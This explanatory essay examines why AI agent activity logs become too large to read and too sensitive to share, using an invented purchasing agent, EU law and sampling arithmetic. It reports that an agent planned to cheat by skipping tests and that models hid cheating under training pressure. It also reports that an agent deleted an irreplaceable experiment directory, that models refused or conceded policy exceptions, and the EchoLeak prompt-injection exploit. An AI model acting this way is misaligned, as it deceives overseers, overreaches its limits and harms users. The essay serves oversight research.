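# Why detailed logs of AI agent activity can be too large to interpret and too sensitive to disclose

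## What an agent activity log contains and who wants to read it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. An activity log is a record of what agents received, did and produced across all their tasks. Engineers keep these logs to find faults. Researchers and legal scholars have also proposed using them to oversee agents, because nobody watches an agent's every step and someone may need to find out afterwards what it did. A log detailed enough for oversight can be too long for people to read and too sensitive to show to many of those who want to read it.

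### One run and its transcript

A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. During a run, the agent makes tool calls, each of which is a single request to an outside program together with the answer that came back. The part of the activity log that covers one run is its transcript. These terms vary. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses "trial" for a run and gives "trace" and "trajectory" as other words for a transcript.

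The developer is the company that built the model, and the operator is the organisation that runs the agent for itself or its customers. Either may hold logs. A reviewer is anyone, inside or outside those organisations, who examines a log to judge how an agent behaved.

An invented manufacturer will serve as the running example. Its purchasing agent completes 2,000 tasks a day, and each run adds 150,000 tokens to the log. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.) To buy parts, the agent asks three suppliers for quotes, and each supplier has a separate confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer. A few entries from one transcript, also invented, might look like this:

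| Timestamp | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Instruction | Buy 4,000 sealed bearings for delivery by 20 March. Get quotes from suppliers A, B and C. Orders above €10,000 need a buyer's approval. |
| 09:14:09 | Reasoning | Stock covers nine days of production, so the delivery date matters as much as the price. |
| 09:14:15 | Tool call no. 17 | Request quote: supplier B, sealed bearings, quantity 4,000 |
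| 11:02:40 | Tool output no. 17 | Supplier B: €3.10 each, delivery 16 March. Confidential under our agreement. |
| 11:03:05 | Reasoning | B is cheapest and meets the date. The total is €12,400, which is above the limit. |
| 11:20:47 | Approval | Buyer approves an order of €12,400 with supplier B. |
| 11:20:52 | Tool call no. 31 | Place order: supplier B, quantity 4,000, €12,400 |
| 11:20:54 | Tool output no. 31 | Order accepted. |

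The reasoning entries are the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and they may not reveal what drove the action. The last entry may also misreport the result. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a reviewer who wants to know whether the bearings are on order has to check the supplier's system as well as the log.

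These eight entries make up well under one per cent of the run. The rest would be catalogue pages, stock tables, emails and the other two quotes. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has standard names for fields like these. Its *gen ai* list has separate fields for the instructions to the model and for the identifier, arguments and result of a tool call. Operators need not fill in every field. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, also from OpenTelemetry, lists the count of output tokens as "recommended" and the full input and output messages as "opt-in". The manufacturer could therefore follow the standard and keep a log that shows how much text the agent produced but includes nothing the suppliers wrote.

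*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a procurement agent that weighs supplier offers against confidential internal price limits and passes large commitments to a human director. In the paper's prototype, runs averaged about 32 tool calls and nine requests for human review. A script approved all the requests automatically. Each of the 25 runs left a different trace, so a reviewer who has read one trace cannot assume that the next run followed the same path.

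### Why researchers proposed logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early proposal in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They worried that agents reduce human involvement. An agent may carry out several consequential actions before anyone notices, and some of its effects may come late or show up only across many cases. Their example is an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period. Any bias could be hard to identify and deeply entrenched by the time someone found it. Tests before release would not be enough to rule out such problems, because operators and users later connect the model to new tools and give it new instructions.

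Chan and colleagues assessed three measures:

- Agent identifiers show the other parties to an interaction that an AI agent is involved, and in some versions which one.
- Real-time monitoring flags or blocks problematic behaviour while it is happening.
- Activity logs preserve certain inputs and outputs, so that investigators can later trace a harm to its source.

Monitoring differs from logging in that it does not require anyone to store a record. A filter in a messaging app can delete a harmful message without anyone keeping the chat. However, a filter catches only what it can recognise on the spot. At the manufacturer, a real-time check could stop an order above €10,000 that lacks an approval. It would be much less useful for discovering that the agent had favoured supplier B for six months without good reason, because someone would have to work that out from many past runs. Chan and colleagues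 also note that record-keeping is common in other fields, citing the US rules on aircraft flight recorders and on the books of securities brokers.

In the same paper, Chan and colleagues warned that more detailed logs are more useful but cost the operator more, take more resources and expertise to analyse, and carry greater privacy risks. If agents take over many human activities, information about the agents comes close to being information about the people they work for, and governments or operators could use it for surveillance. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended giving each party only the access it needs for a legitimate purpose. They did not call for immediate adoption of any of the three measures. They also wrote that visibility "is not by itself sufficient", since people harmed by an agent may have no power to intervene even when they know exactly what it did.

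People may also be unable to keep up with what agents do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats this as a standard problem in the economics of delegation, in which the person who hands over a task knows less about the work than the person who does it. Employers respond with supervision and performance reviews, but they can rarely monitor even human workers completely, because doing so costs too much or requires skills they lack. Kolt argues that AI agents make this problem worse in several ways. Monitoring them will be expensive, especially if they work at superhuman speed and scale. Some of their tasks, such as making business decisions for an online shop, are hard to judge even with all the facts. Agents may also act in ways that a human supervisor would not think to look for.

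Kolt concludes that human oversight is not adequate on its own. Using other AI agents as monitors is promising, but they are open to the same failures as the agents they watch, and people may come to rely on them too much. Kolt also supports logging, because designers can make an agent record its activities automatically and in detail, which nobody can do with a human employee. These views are compatible because automatic recording removes the work of writing the record but not the work of reading it, which it may even increase. The argument is conceptual. It gives a reason to expect monitoring to fail at scale, but Kolt does not measure how often reviewers miss misconduct. Kolt notes that the European Union's AI Act already imposes monitoring and record-keeping duties on some providers.

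### Readers and their needs

Much of the trouble with logs comes from the number of different people who want to use them. Engineers want nearly everything, and *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows why. The institute, which tests advanced models, ran agents based on nine models on 71 cybersecurity exercises and collected 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. The transcripts revealed reasons for failure that success rates alone would have hidden. One agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another had set off the model provider's own policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, with about 30% of their messages declaring in effect that the task was impossible. All of these behaviours lower a success rate without showing that the model lacks the skill. An engineer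 at the manufacturer who wants to know why a run ended without an order may likewise need the full tool outputs.

The operator's managers need something shorter and more current. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that operators need current risk signals and the status of cases that have gone to a human. For the purchasing agent, these might be a list of orders awaiting approval and a warning when spending with one supplier jumps. Auditors care more about authority than about the flow of work. They need to know which policy applied at the time, what permissions the agent had, which version of the model was running, and who overrode what. For the bearings order, an auditor would check that the €10,000 limit was in force that morning and that the buyer who approved the order was authorized to do so.

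Regulators often start with a complaint. Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator that receives reports of an agent running financial scams, uses the agent's identifier to find its operator, and asks the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down. Some regulators will also want to combine records across companies, and they may need names to do so. The US commodities regulator already collects identifying information on large traders so it can add up the positions they hold with different brokers.

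A court must decide what caused a harm and who is responsible, and the relevant evidence may come from well outside the run in dispute. US agency law can hold someone liable for negligence in selecting or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a similar rule could apply to companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, a lawyer suing the manufacturer over one bad order would have good reason to request months of earlier transcripts to see whether the company had overlooked similar mistakes.

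People outside the company whom the agent's actions affect may need the least text, and are probably the worst placed to get it. According to Shi and DiFranzo, they may need only the action that involved them, the authority the operator claims for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to seek a correction. If supplier C suspects that the agent never considered its quote, one log entry could settle the question. The whole transcript would also settle it, but would reveal competitors' prices to supplier C. A short summary would avoid that problem, but might omit the detail supplier C needs to press its complaint. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for separate readers, all tied to the same underlying record so that a later explanation cannot depart from what happened.

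Public descriptions of agents cover recording much more fully than what happens after a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artifacts, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They coded whether a reader could clearly see certain functions in each one. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 artifacts, and a way to undo, pause or compensate for an action's effects (recovery) in 2. Only 1 clearly showed a way for a person to contest an action and obtain a review, and it was a general work on designing AI that people can challenge, not an account of a working agent. The standard was fairly strict. Simply retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a feedback form with no review behind it did not count as a way to contest. Many more artifacts were coded "partial", 38 for recovery and 28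 for contesting.

These counts cover only public documents, so they do not show that operators lack recovery or complaint procedures. A company may have controls that it has never disclosed. Shi and DiFranzo also chose artifacts rich in technical detail instead of drawing a representative sample, and one person did all the coding. Research papers have little reason to discuss complaint procedures, but the imbalance also appeared in the other 17 documents, where traces were clear in 9, recovery in none and contesting in 1. That sample is small, but it fits Chan and colleagues' earlier warning that a good record of an agent's actions does not give anyone the means to correct them.

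The manufacturer's log grows by 300 million tokens a day, or about 225 million words, which is far more than its staff could read. It is also sensitive, because it contains three suppliers' confidential prices and may contain passwords, personal data and details of how the developer's model works. Adding detail to help an investigator makes the log larger and more sensitive. If detail is removed to protect a supplier, the investigator may lose the entry they needed.

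## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

The manufacturer has to decide what to log before it knows what will go wrong. If the log omits a supplier's email, running the task again may not recover it, because the agent can take a different path the second time. But the manufacturer has to protect any copy it keeps for as long as the copy exists, and a court may later demand it. The main choices are which events to record, whether to keep their full text and the chain of thought, who holds the log, and when to delete it.

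### Which events to record

Besides entries like those in the bearings transcript, a log can include metadata such as token counts and error codes, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) points out. When the agent is being tested, the log may also include the task description and the score.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work backwards from what an investigator would need. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and they sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

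- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as poor training data or a filter that misses malicious text.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools and the information the agent met along the way.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an input. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

Some records help identify all three groups of causes, while others help with only one. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and the metadata can point to any kind of cause. User instructions and outside material such as web pages help identify contextual factors. Logs from the scaffolding, the ordinary program code that assembles the model's prompts and passes on its tool calls, help identify system factors. Suppose the manufacturer receives 40,000 bearings after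 its agent asked for 4,000. A log of the model alone would show its request for 4,000 and the returned figure of 40,000. Only the scaffolding's log would show that a formatting fault had added a zero in between.

Investigators may also want facts that the agent never saw. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers record the state of a tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They note that a browser agent's log consists of snapshots, which may not show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. To re-run an incident, investigators would need the complete inputs, the exact model version and settings such as the random seed.

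Recording all this has drawbacks, although for text, storage is a minor one. At roughly four characters a token, the manufacturer's 300 million tokens a day come to a little over a gigabyte, and six months of them would fit on a good laptop. Images and sensor data can take up much more space. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) mentions mobile apps that generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. The paper adds that logging can slow down systems that must respond in real time, and that logging software can itself be a weak point. In 2021 a flaw in log4j, a popular logging tool, put many of the systems that relied on it at risk.

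### Recording the people around the agent

Some of the most useful entries describe what people did. In the bearings run, the buyer's approval at 11:20:47 is the only evidence that the manufacturer enforced its €10,000 limit. Chappidi and colleagues studied how such record-keeping affects the organisations that do it, building on an idea that Philip Agre called "capture" in 1993. Before a computer can track an activity, someone has to rearrange it into units it can record, and the people involved then adapt to the recording. At the manufacturer, approval has to become a click with a timestamp, and a phone call in which the buyer questioned the price would leave no trace.

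Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customer details or more serious about documentation. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One had seen people alter data in bulk to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit. Almost half (47%) said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one respondent spoke of an "Orwellian feeling".

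The survey covered algorithmic systems of all kinds, from recruitment to logistics, and relied on one employee's account of each workplace, so it cannot be used to estimate how often people evade the logging of AI agents. It does show that the human part of a record can be misleading for reasons unrelated to the AI. For example, if the manufacturer's managers ranked buyers by how quickly they cleared the queue, buyers would have a reason to approve orders without reading them, and many of the logged approvals would mean very little.

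Leaving people out of the log would be worse, because an auditor could not check the limit at all. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies restricting the use of such records for worker surveillance. Only 18% of respondents agreed that potential re-use of data was a concern for their record-keeping, which suggests that few see the need for these policies.

### Full text or metadata

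Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other components by default. Their case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories described the exploit but left out the details that would explain why Copilot complied. Ezell and colleagues write that an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning to find out.

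The purchasing agent is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. If supplier B hid an instruction in its quote for AI agents to prefer supplier B, metadata would show only that an email arrived and an order followed. The table shows what the manufacturer could learn about the bearings order from each level of detail.

| What the manufacturer stores | What an investigator could establish | What a leak would expose |
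|---|---|---|
| Times, tool names and token counts | The agent requested quotes and placed an order two hours later | Little beyond the pattern of business |
| The above, plus the details of each order and approval | Supplier B won, at €12,400, with a buyer's approval | One supplier's price and one employee's name |
| Full text of all inputs and outputs | Whether B really was cheapest, and whether its email contained hidden instructions | All three suppliers' prices, and whatever else was in the emails |
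| Full text plus chain of thought | The reason the agent gave for choosing B | All of the above, plus the agent's reasoning about its employer's needs |

The right-hand column shows the argument against recording full text. The argument is partly legal. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from retaining certain logs at all, so the manufacturer should check its three supplier agreements before it turns on full recording. Full recording also exposes information about people who never chose to deal with an AI agent. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about users, and 29% said it recorded information about the employees of other organisations.

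Cutting data to protect privacy can also defeat the purpose of the log. Chappidi and colleagues cite a face recognition system used by police in South Wales. The system deleted the images of people it did not recognise, which protected those people but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

A company could compromise by keeping full text only for important runs, such as orders above €10,000. This would greatly reduce the volume, but it works only when the company can tell in advance which runs matter. It would miss an agent that favoured supplier B across hundreds of small orders. For an agent that spends money, it seems better to keep the full text of everything for a limited time and the order details for longer.

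### Whether to keep the chain of thought

A chain of thought sometimes contains an explicit plan. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. A reviewer with only a record of the agent's actions would have seen the skipped tests but might have attributed them to a misunderstanding.

An agent's stated reasoning may not be what drove its action. "B is cheapest and meets the date" might be the real reason for the bearings order, or a plausible one that the model produced after a hidden instruction had influenced the choice. A reviewer can use the sentence as a lead and compare the three quotes, which is another reason to store the quotes. Training can make the stated reasoning even less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which strong penalties for reasoning about cheating led models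 to hide the behaviour. Storing a chain of thought doesn't create this pressure, but if a developer used stored reasoning to train the objectionable parts away, later logs could look cleaner without any improvement in what the agent does.

The chain of thought is also the entry that an operator is least sure of getting. Ezell and colleagues list it among the information that developers and operators may have but others may lack, and an operator that rents its model depends on what the developer passes on. The manufacturer might receive all of the reasoning, a summary or nothing. Sharing it further is also difficult, because voluntary incident databases usually do not include it and, when Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, there was no dedicated secure system for exchanging such material between organisations. An operator that can get the chain of thought should probably keep it, since it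 can help with every kind of cause. The log may still be incomplete, however, and logs that lack the chain of thought can be useful too.

### Who holds the log

One reason for the operator to hold the log is that it already has the orders, contracts and emails needed to make sense of a transcript. But the operator may also be at fault, and so have an interest in what the record shows. The developer or software supplier has the system documentation and can compare incidents across customers. But Ezell and colleagues note that developers' incident data stays inside each company, and that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Storing the log with a cloud company makes it easier to keep more, but adds another party to trust. One of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents worried that cloud providers might use the records for their own purposes.

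In practice, a customer's access to an agent's records often depends on its contract with the supplier. The law firm Clifford Chance warns in *Agentic AI* (2026) that many companies still buy agents under agreements written for ordinary software. Without explicit rights, a customer may be unable to see logs or decision traces, or to get the supplier's cooperation in an investigation. Many of these agreements also make the customer responsible for legal compliance, so the company that has to explain an agent's action to a regulator may have no access to the evidence. Clifford Chance thinks customers may be able to negotiate audit rights for expensive or custom-built systems, but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools. The firm has an interest in the problem because it advises companies on such contracts, but a buyer can easily check its own agreement for these gaps.

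Even a good contract with one supplier will not produce a full record if several companies' agents share the work. If supplier B answers quote requests with its own sales agent, and a freight company's agent books the delivery, the manufacturer's log would contain the messages it sent and received. The instructions and reasoning behind B's price would be in B's log, and the reason for a late delivery might be in the freight company's. Chan and colleagues hoped that logs could help researchers model how a malfunction spreads through a network of agents, or detect undesirable communication between agents. Someone would first have to combine records that the companies have commercial reasons to keep separate.

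Records can also disappear or change after the event, as some did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tamper-evident storage can reveal a change, but it cannot restore an entry if no other copy exists.

### How long to keep it

Short retention protects everyone whose data is in the log, but it makes slow-developing harms harder to detect. If the manufacturer deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would still catch a duplicate order but would probably miss a six-month drift towards supplier B, because five months of the quotes would be gone by the time the accounts looked odd.

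Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited initial period, which the holder could extend if an investigation became necessary. They would keep logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent has access to accounts for making online purchases. Lawsuits can also delay deletion, since a company may have a duty to preserve evidence.

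#### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes logging duties only on "high-risk" systems. Broadly, these are systems that serve as safety components in regulated products (Annex I) and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment (Annex III). An agent that buys bearings would probably fall outside both groups, but one that screens the manufacturer's job applicants would normally be high-risk. The Act's "provider" is roughly the company that builds the system or sells it under its own name, and its "deployer" is what this section calls the operator. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

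The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring. Only remote biometric identification systems have a minimum list of entries: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, Article 12 does not mention full text or chains of thought.

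Article 19, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's text, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both requirements apply unless other law, in particular the law on personal data, provides otherwise. The deployer's duty covers only logs under its control, so a customer whose supplier keeps the log to itself may have no logs it is required to keep. Article 26 also requires employers to inform affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

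None of these duties applied as of early December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but the Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products where other EU law protects people equally well. Also, a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

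The postponement does not settle what counts as a sufficient log. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Companies may also lack basic preparation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

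#### Whether this conflicts with the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, pushes organisations to keep less data. Chappidi and colleagues name three data protection principles that apply to logs. Purpose limitation means keeping and using records only for specific purposes, data minimisation means recording only what those purposes need, and storage limitation means keeping records only as long as those purposes require. Chappidi and colleagues warn that recording widely at first and narrowing the log later may not respect these principles.

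On paper, the AI Act and the GDPR are compatible. The AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected, data protection law takes precedence over its retention articles, and Article 12 requires logging only relevant events. The six-month minimum gives a company a reason to keep the personal data in those events for six months, but it does not by itself justify keeping the rest of the transcript, or keeping anything for three years.

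Minimisation conflicts with investigation in practice because it requires a company to know in advance what it needs, while an investigator often cannot tell which email mattered until after the harm. There is also plenty of confusion about the rules. One respondent told Chappidi and colleagues that the GDPR and other regulations require "endless retention" of business records, which is nearly the opposite of storage limitation. A defensible schedule for the manufacturer's recruitment agent might keep full transcripts for six months and a much less detailed record of decisions and approvals for longer, with a written reason for each period. The company would have to accept that some harms will surface only after the transcripts have been deleted.

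### A market that records nearly everything

US securities regulators have tried the most ambitious option, a central record of orders and trades in US securities markets called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the plan for it in 2016, and a company called CAT LLC acts for the exchanges that are parties to the plan. The audit trail combines records from many firms. An investigator would lack such a combined record if several companies' AI agents had shared a task.

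An SEC order of March 2026 repeats CAT LLC's figures of 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total is roughly 610 billion events a day over about 252 trading days. Cloud computing fees were almost unchanged, at $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024, so the fee per million events fell from about $1.25 to $0.88.

Total costs were much harder to predict. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails*, a summary of an SEC document, puts the 2016 estimate of operating costs at $55.8 million and the 2025 budget at more than $248 million. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million. In a fact sheet, the SEC (2026) attributes the growth in costs partly to trading volumes far higher than it had expected. Once a regulator has required a complete record, the people who run it cannot simply decide to record less. CAT LLC said it had already made the savings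 within its control and needed the SEC's approval for larger ones.

In January 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) changed the rules for the part of the CAT that held customer and account information. According to PolicyRisk, the CAT no longer has to store names, addresses, birth years, Social Security numbers or account numbers. A regulator who needs a name must now get it elsewhere, presumably from the broker.

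The SEC is reviewing the whole arrangement. Its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail*, issued on 16 April 2026, raises privacy, civil liberties, cost and cybersecurity, and asks for public comment by 22 June, before any decision on new rules. The release did not change the 2016 plan, which still applies as amended. SIFMA, a trade group for the securities industry, argues in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should run the system directly and pay for it from its own budget. SIFMA's members have an obvious interest in who pays, but the SEC's account also includes the cost overruns that SIFMA complains of.

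The CAT shows that an industry can collect records on this scale, and at a falling cost per event. It is weaker evidence that anyone could make sense of a similar quantity of agent transcripts, because trading events have prescribed fields that a computer can sort and add up, whereas most of a transcript is free text. Personal details are also harder to remove from free text. The CAT kept customer details in a separate system, so the SEC could remove them and leave the trading record in place. At the manufacturer, a salesperson's name may appear in an email, a tool output and the agent's reasoning in a single run.

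## Reading logs that are too long for people

The manufacturer's purchasing agent adds 300 million tokens (225 million words) to the log every day. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 15,000 hours to read them, so the company would have to hire almost 1,900 people to read for eight hours a day. Each of them would get through about one run a day, because a single run takes seven and a half hours to read.

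Experienced reviewers go faster by skipping much of the text. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked four people with expertise in software engineering and debugging to mark the errors in 148 agent transcripts. Each transcript took 30 to 40 minutes and cost $12.66 in pay. The raw transcripts of web research tasks averaged roughly 290,000 tokens, which would take 14 hours to read word for word, and those of software tasks were longer. The annotators must have skipped most of the text, although they largely agreed with one another in a check on 63 transcripts. At their pace, reviewing the manufacturer's 2,000 daily runs would still take at least 1,000 hours and cost about $25,000.

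### Why length is only part of the burden

The entries in a transcript depend on one another. "Order accepted" at 11:20:54 is unremarkable by itself. To judge it, a reviewer has to remember the €10,000 limit from the instruction, notice that the order exceeded it, find the buyer's approval and check that it covered the same amount. Hundreds of pages of catalogue text may separate these entries, so ten colleagues who each read a tenth of the transcript could easily miss a problem that one person reading all of it would see.

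When several agents share a task, someone also has to combine their logs. A human reviewer may struggle to work out what the agents did as a group, even when each agent's log is clear. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this problem "oversight illegibility" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The agents plan in their separate contexts and in messages to each other, so no single log contains the full chain of reasoning.

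Reid and colleagues give three reasons a reviewer may fail to trace a harm to one agent. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better record-keeping helps with the first two problems. In the third case, a reviewer can only attribute the harm to the agents as a group.

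Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, produced this last situation in a simulated customer service department. In one run, four agents each paid the same customer an amount that agent was allowed to pay. Together they paid $54.99, above the company's limit of $40 per customer per quarter. Anyone who read only one agent's transcript would have found nothing wrong. The agents broke the shared limit in 47 of 60 runs, but the researchers had designed the simulation so that this could happen, so the figure is not an estimate for real companies. Once the payment system checked the running total, none of 20 new runs exceeded the limit, and nobody had to read a transcript. Where a company can state a rule this precisely, it should probably have a program enforce it and leave reviewers free for other work.

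Reviewers also get worse at catching mistakes as the volume rises. Reid and colleagues say that people who face a constant stream of requests come to trust the automated output too much, approve by reflex and eventually lose the skills needed to spot errors. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. They drew on existing research and conversations with practitioners, and did not measure how heavy a load is too heavy.

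### Why checking outcomes is not enough

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that checking only an agent's results is misleading. The manufacturer would be doing this if it ignored an unreadable log and just confirmed that 4,000 bearings arrived by 20 March at a reasonable price. They are writing about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to measure and compare agents. An agent may pass a test because it found the answer online, or fail because the test is broken. It may also pass but have weaknesses that matter more in real use, or do something harmful on the way to a correct answer.

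Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline as their case study, a benchmark in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and another AI model plays the customer. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which more capable models did worse. They had AI models judge whether each result deserved to pass, then checked the tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, some because the instructions were ambiguous and others because the official answer contradicted the airline's own policy. Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models on a strict measure of reliability rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in to customers who pushed for an exception to the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

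A successful outcome can also hide damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The project built correctly, and the test recorded a success.

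Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that reading logs is too expensive and that AI readers will introduce errors of their own. They argue that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than paying for additional test runs, though they don't claim that log analysis is sufficient.

This is a convincing argument for reading some transcripts, but it does not solve the manufacturer's problem. The case study had 50 tasks, few enough for people to check each one, and the same faults recurred across 13 models. The manufacturer has 2,000 different purchases a day and no list of correct answers. Outcome checks are still useful because they are easy to run and can catch a false entry in the log.

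Kirgis and colleagues' most useful advice for an operator may be to decide what question to answer before reading any logs, which is also the first step in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, so the search should be broad and let people discard the false alarms. A reviewer who wants to know how often an agent favours supplier B needs a representative set of runs and a good idea of how often the classification is wrong.

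### What a random sample can show

The manufacturer could have its staff read a few runs chosen at random. If a fraction *p* of all runs contains a certain fault, the chance that *n* random runs are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A reviewer who finds no fault in *n* runs can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

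If reviewers read 300 runs and find nothing wrong, the fault rate is probably below 1%. At 2,000 runs a day, there could still be up to 20 bad runs daily. The same calculation shows how many runs reviewers must read to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, for a given fault rate.

| How common the fault is | Runs to read | Share of the agent's output | Hours of word-for-word reading |
|---|---|---|---|
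| 1 run in 10 | about 30 | 1.5% of one day | about 220 |
| 1 run in 100 | about 300 | 15% of one day | about 2,250 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 15 full days | about 225,000 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 150 full days | about 2.25 million |

For the rarest fault, the staff would have to read everything the agent did for five months. They could expect to find about three cases, but would still have a 5% chance of finding none. Even this is optimistic, because the formula only holds if reviewers recognise the fault every time it appears. If they notice it only half the time, they need twice as many runs. They also have to start the count again whenever the developer updates the model, since last month's runs may be poor evidence of how the new version behaves.

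Random samples are much better at finding common faults, and reviewers can then use a program to count what they found. The UK AI Security Institute did this with its 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity exercises. Staff first read some of the failed attempts at ten tasks and noted odd behaviour, then ran simple programs over the transcripts. A chart of transcript lengths showed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Staff could discover this without reading an 800-message transcript in full. It changed the result, because the institute could no longer say whether the model was able to solve tasks it had never tried.

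Counting works best on crude, repetitive behaviour. The institute also used a language model to label messages, but it saw one message at a time, without the tool calls or the reasoning, and covered only some of the transcripts. The institute wrote that a better protocol would choose the sample in a way that put statistical limits on how common each behaviour was. At the manufacturer, a monthly count of orders by supplier would probably reveal a drift towards supplier B sooner than reading transcripts would, but someone would have to read them to find out why.

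#### When risk-based sampling does better

Reviewers can also focus on the runs most likely to contain something serious. Reid and colleagues propose letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review any that are irreversible, high-impact, new or uncertain.

Risk-based sampling helps more when the company can better predict which runs contain faults. Suppose that 2% of the manufacturer's runs, or 40 a day, place orders above €10,000, and that these runs contain 80% of the serious faults. A fault that affects 1 run in 100,000 overall would then affect 1 in 2,500 of the large orders. Reviewers would have a 95% chance of seeing it after reading 7,500 large orders, a fortieth of the number of runs they would have to read if they sampled from all runs at random. At the pace of the *TRAIL* annotators, three or four people could read all 40 large orders each day.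 However, 7,500 large orders would take about 190 days to come in, so risk-based sampling would save labour here but find the fault no sooner than reading every run would.

A wrong guess about where the faults are can make the method do worse than chance, for the same reason that keeping full text only for large orders is risky. So it makes sense to spend part of the reading time on a random sample of everything else.

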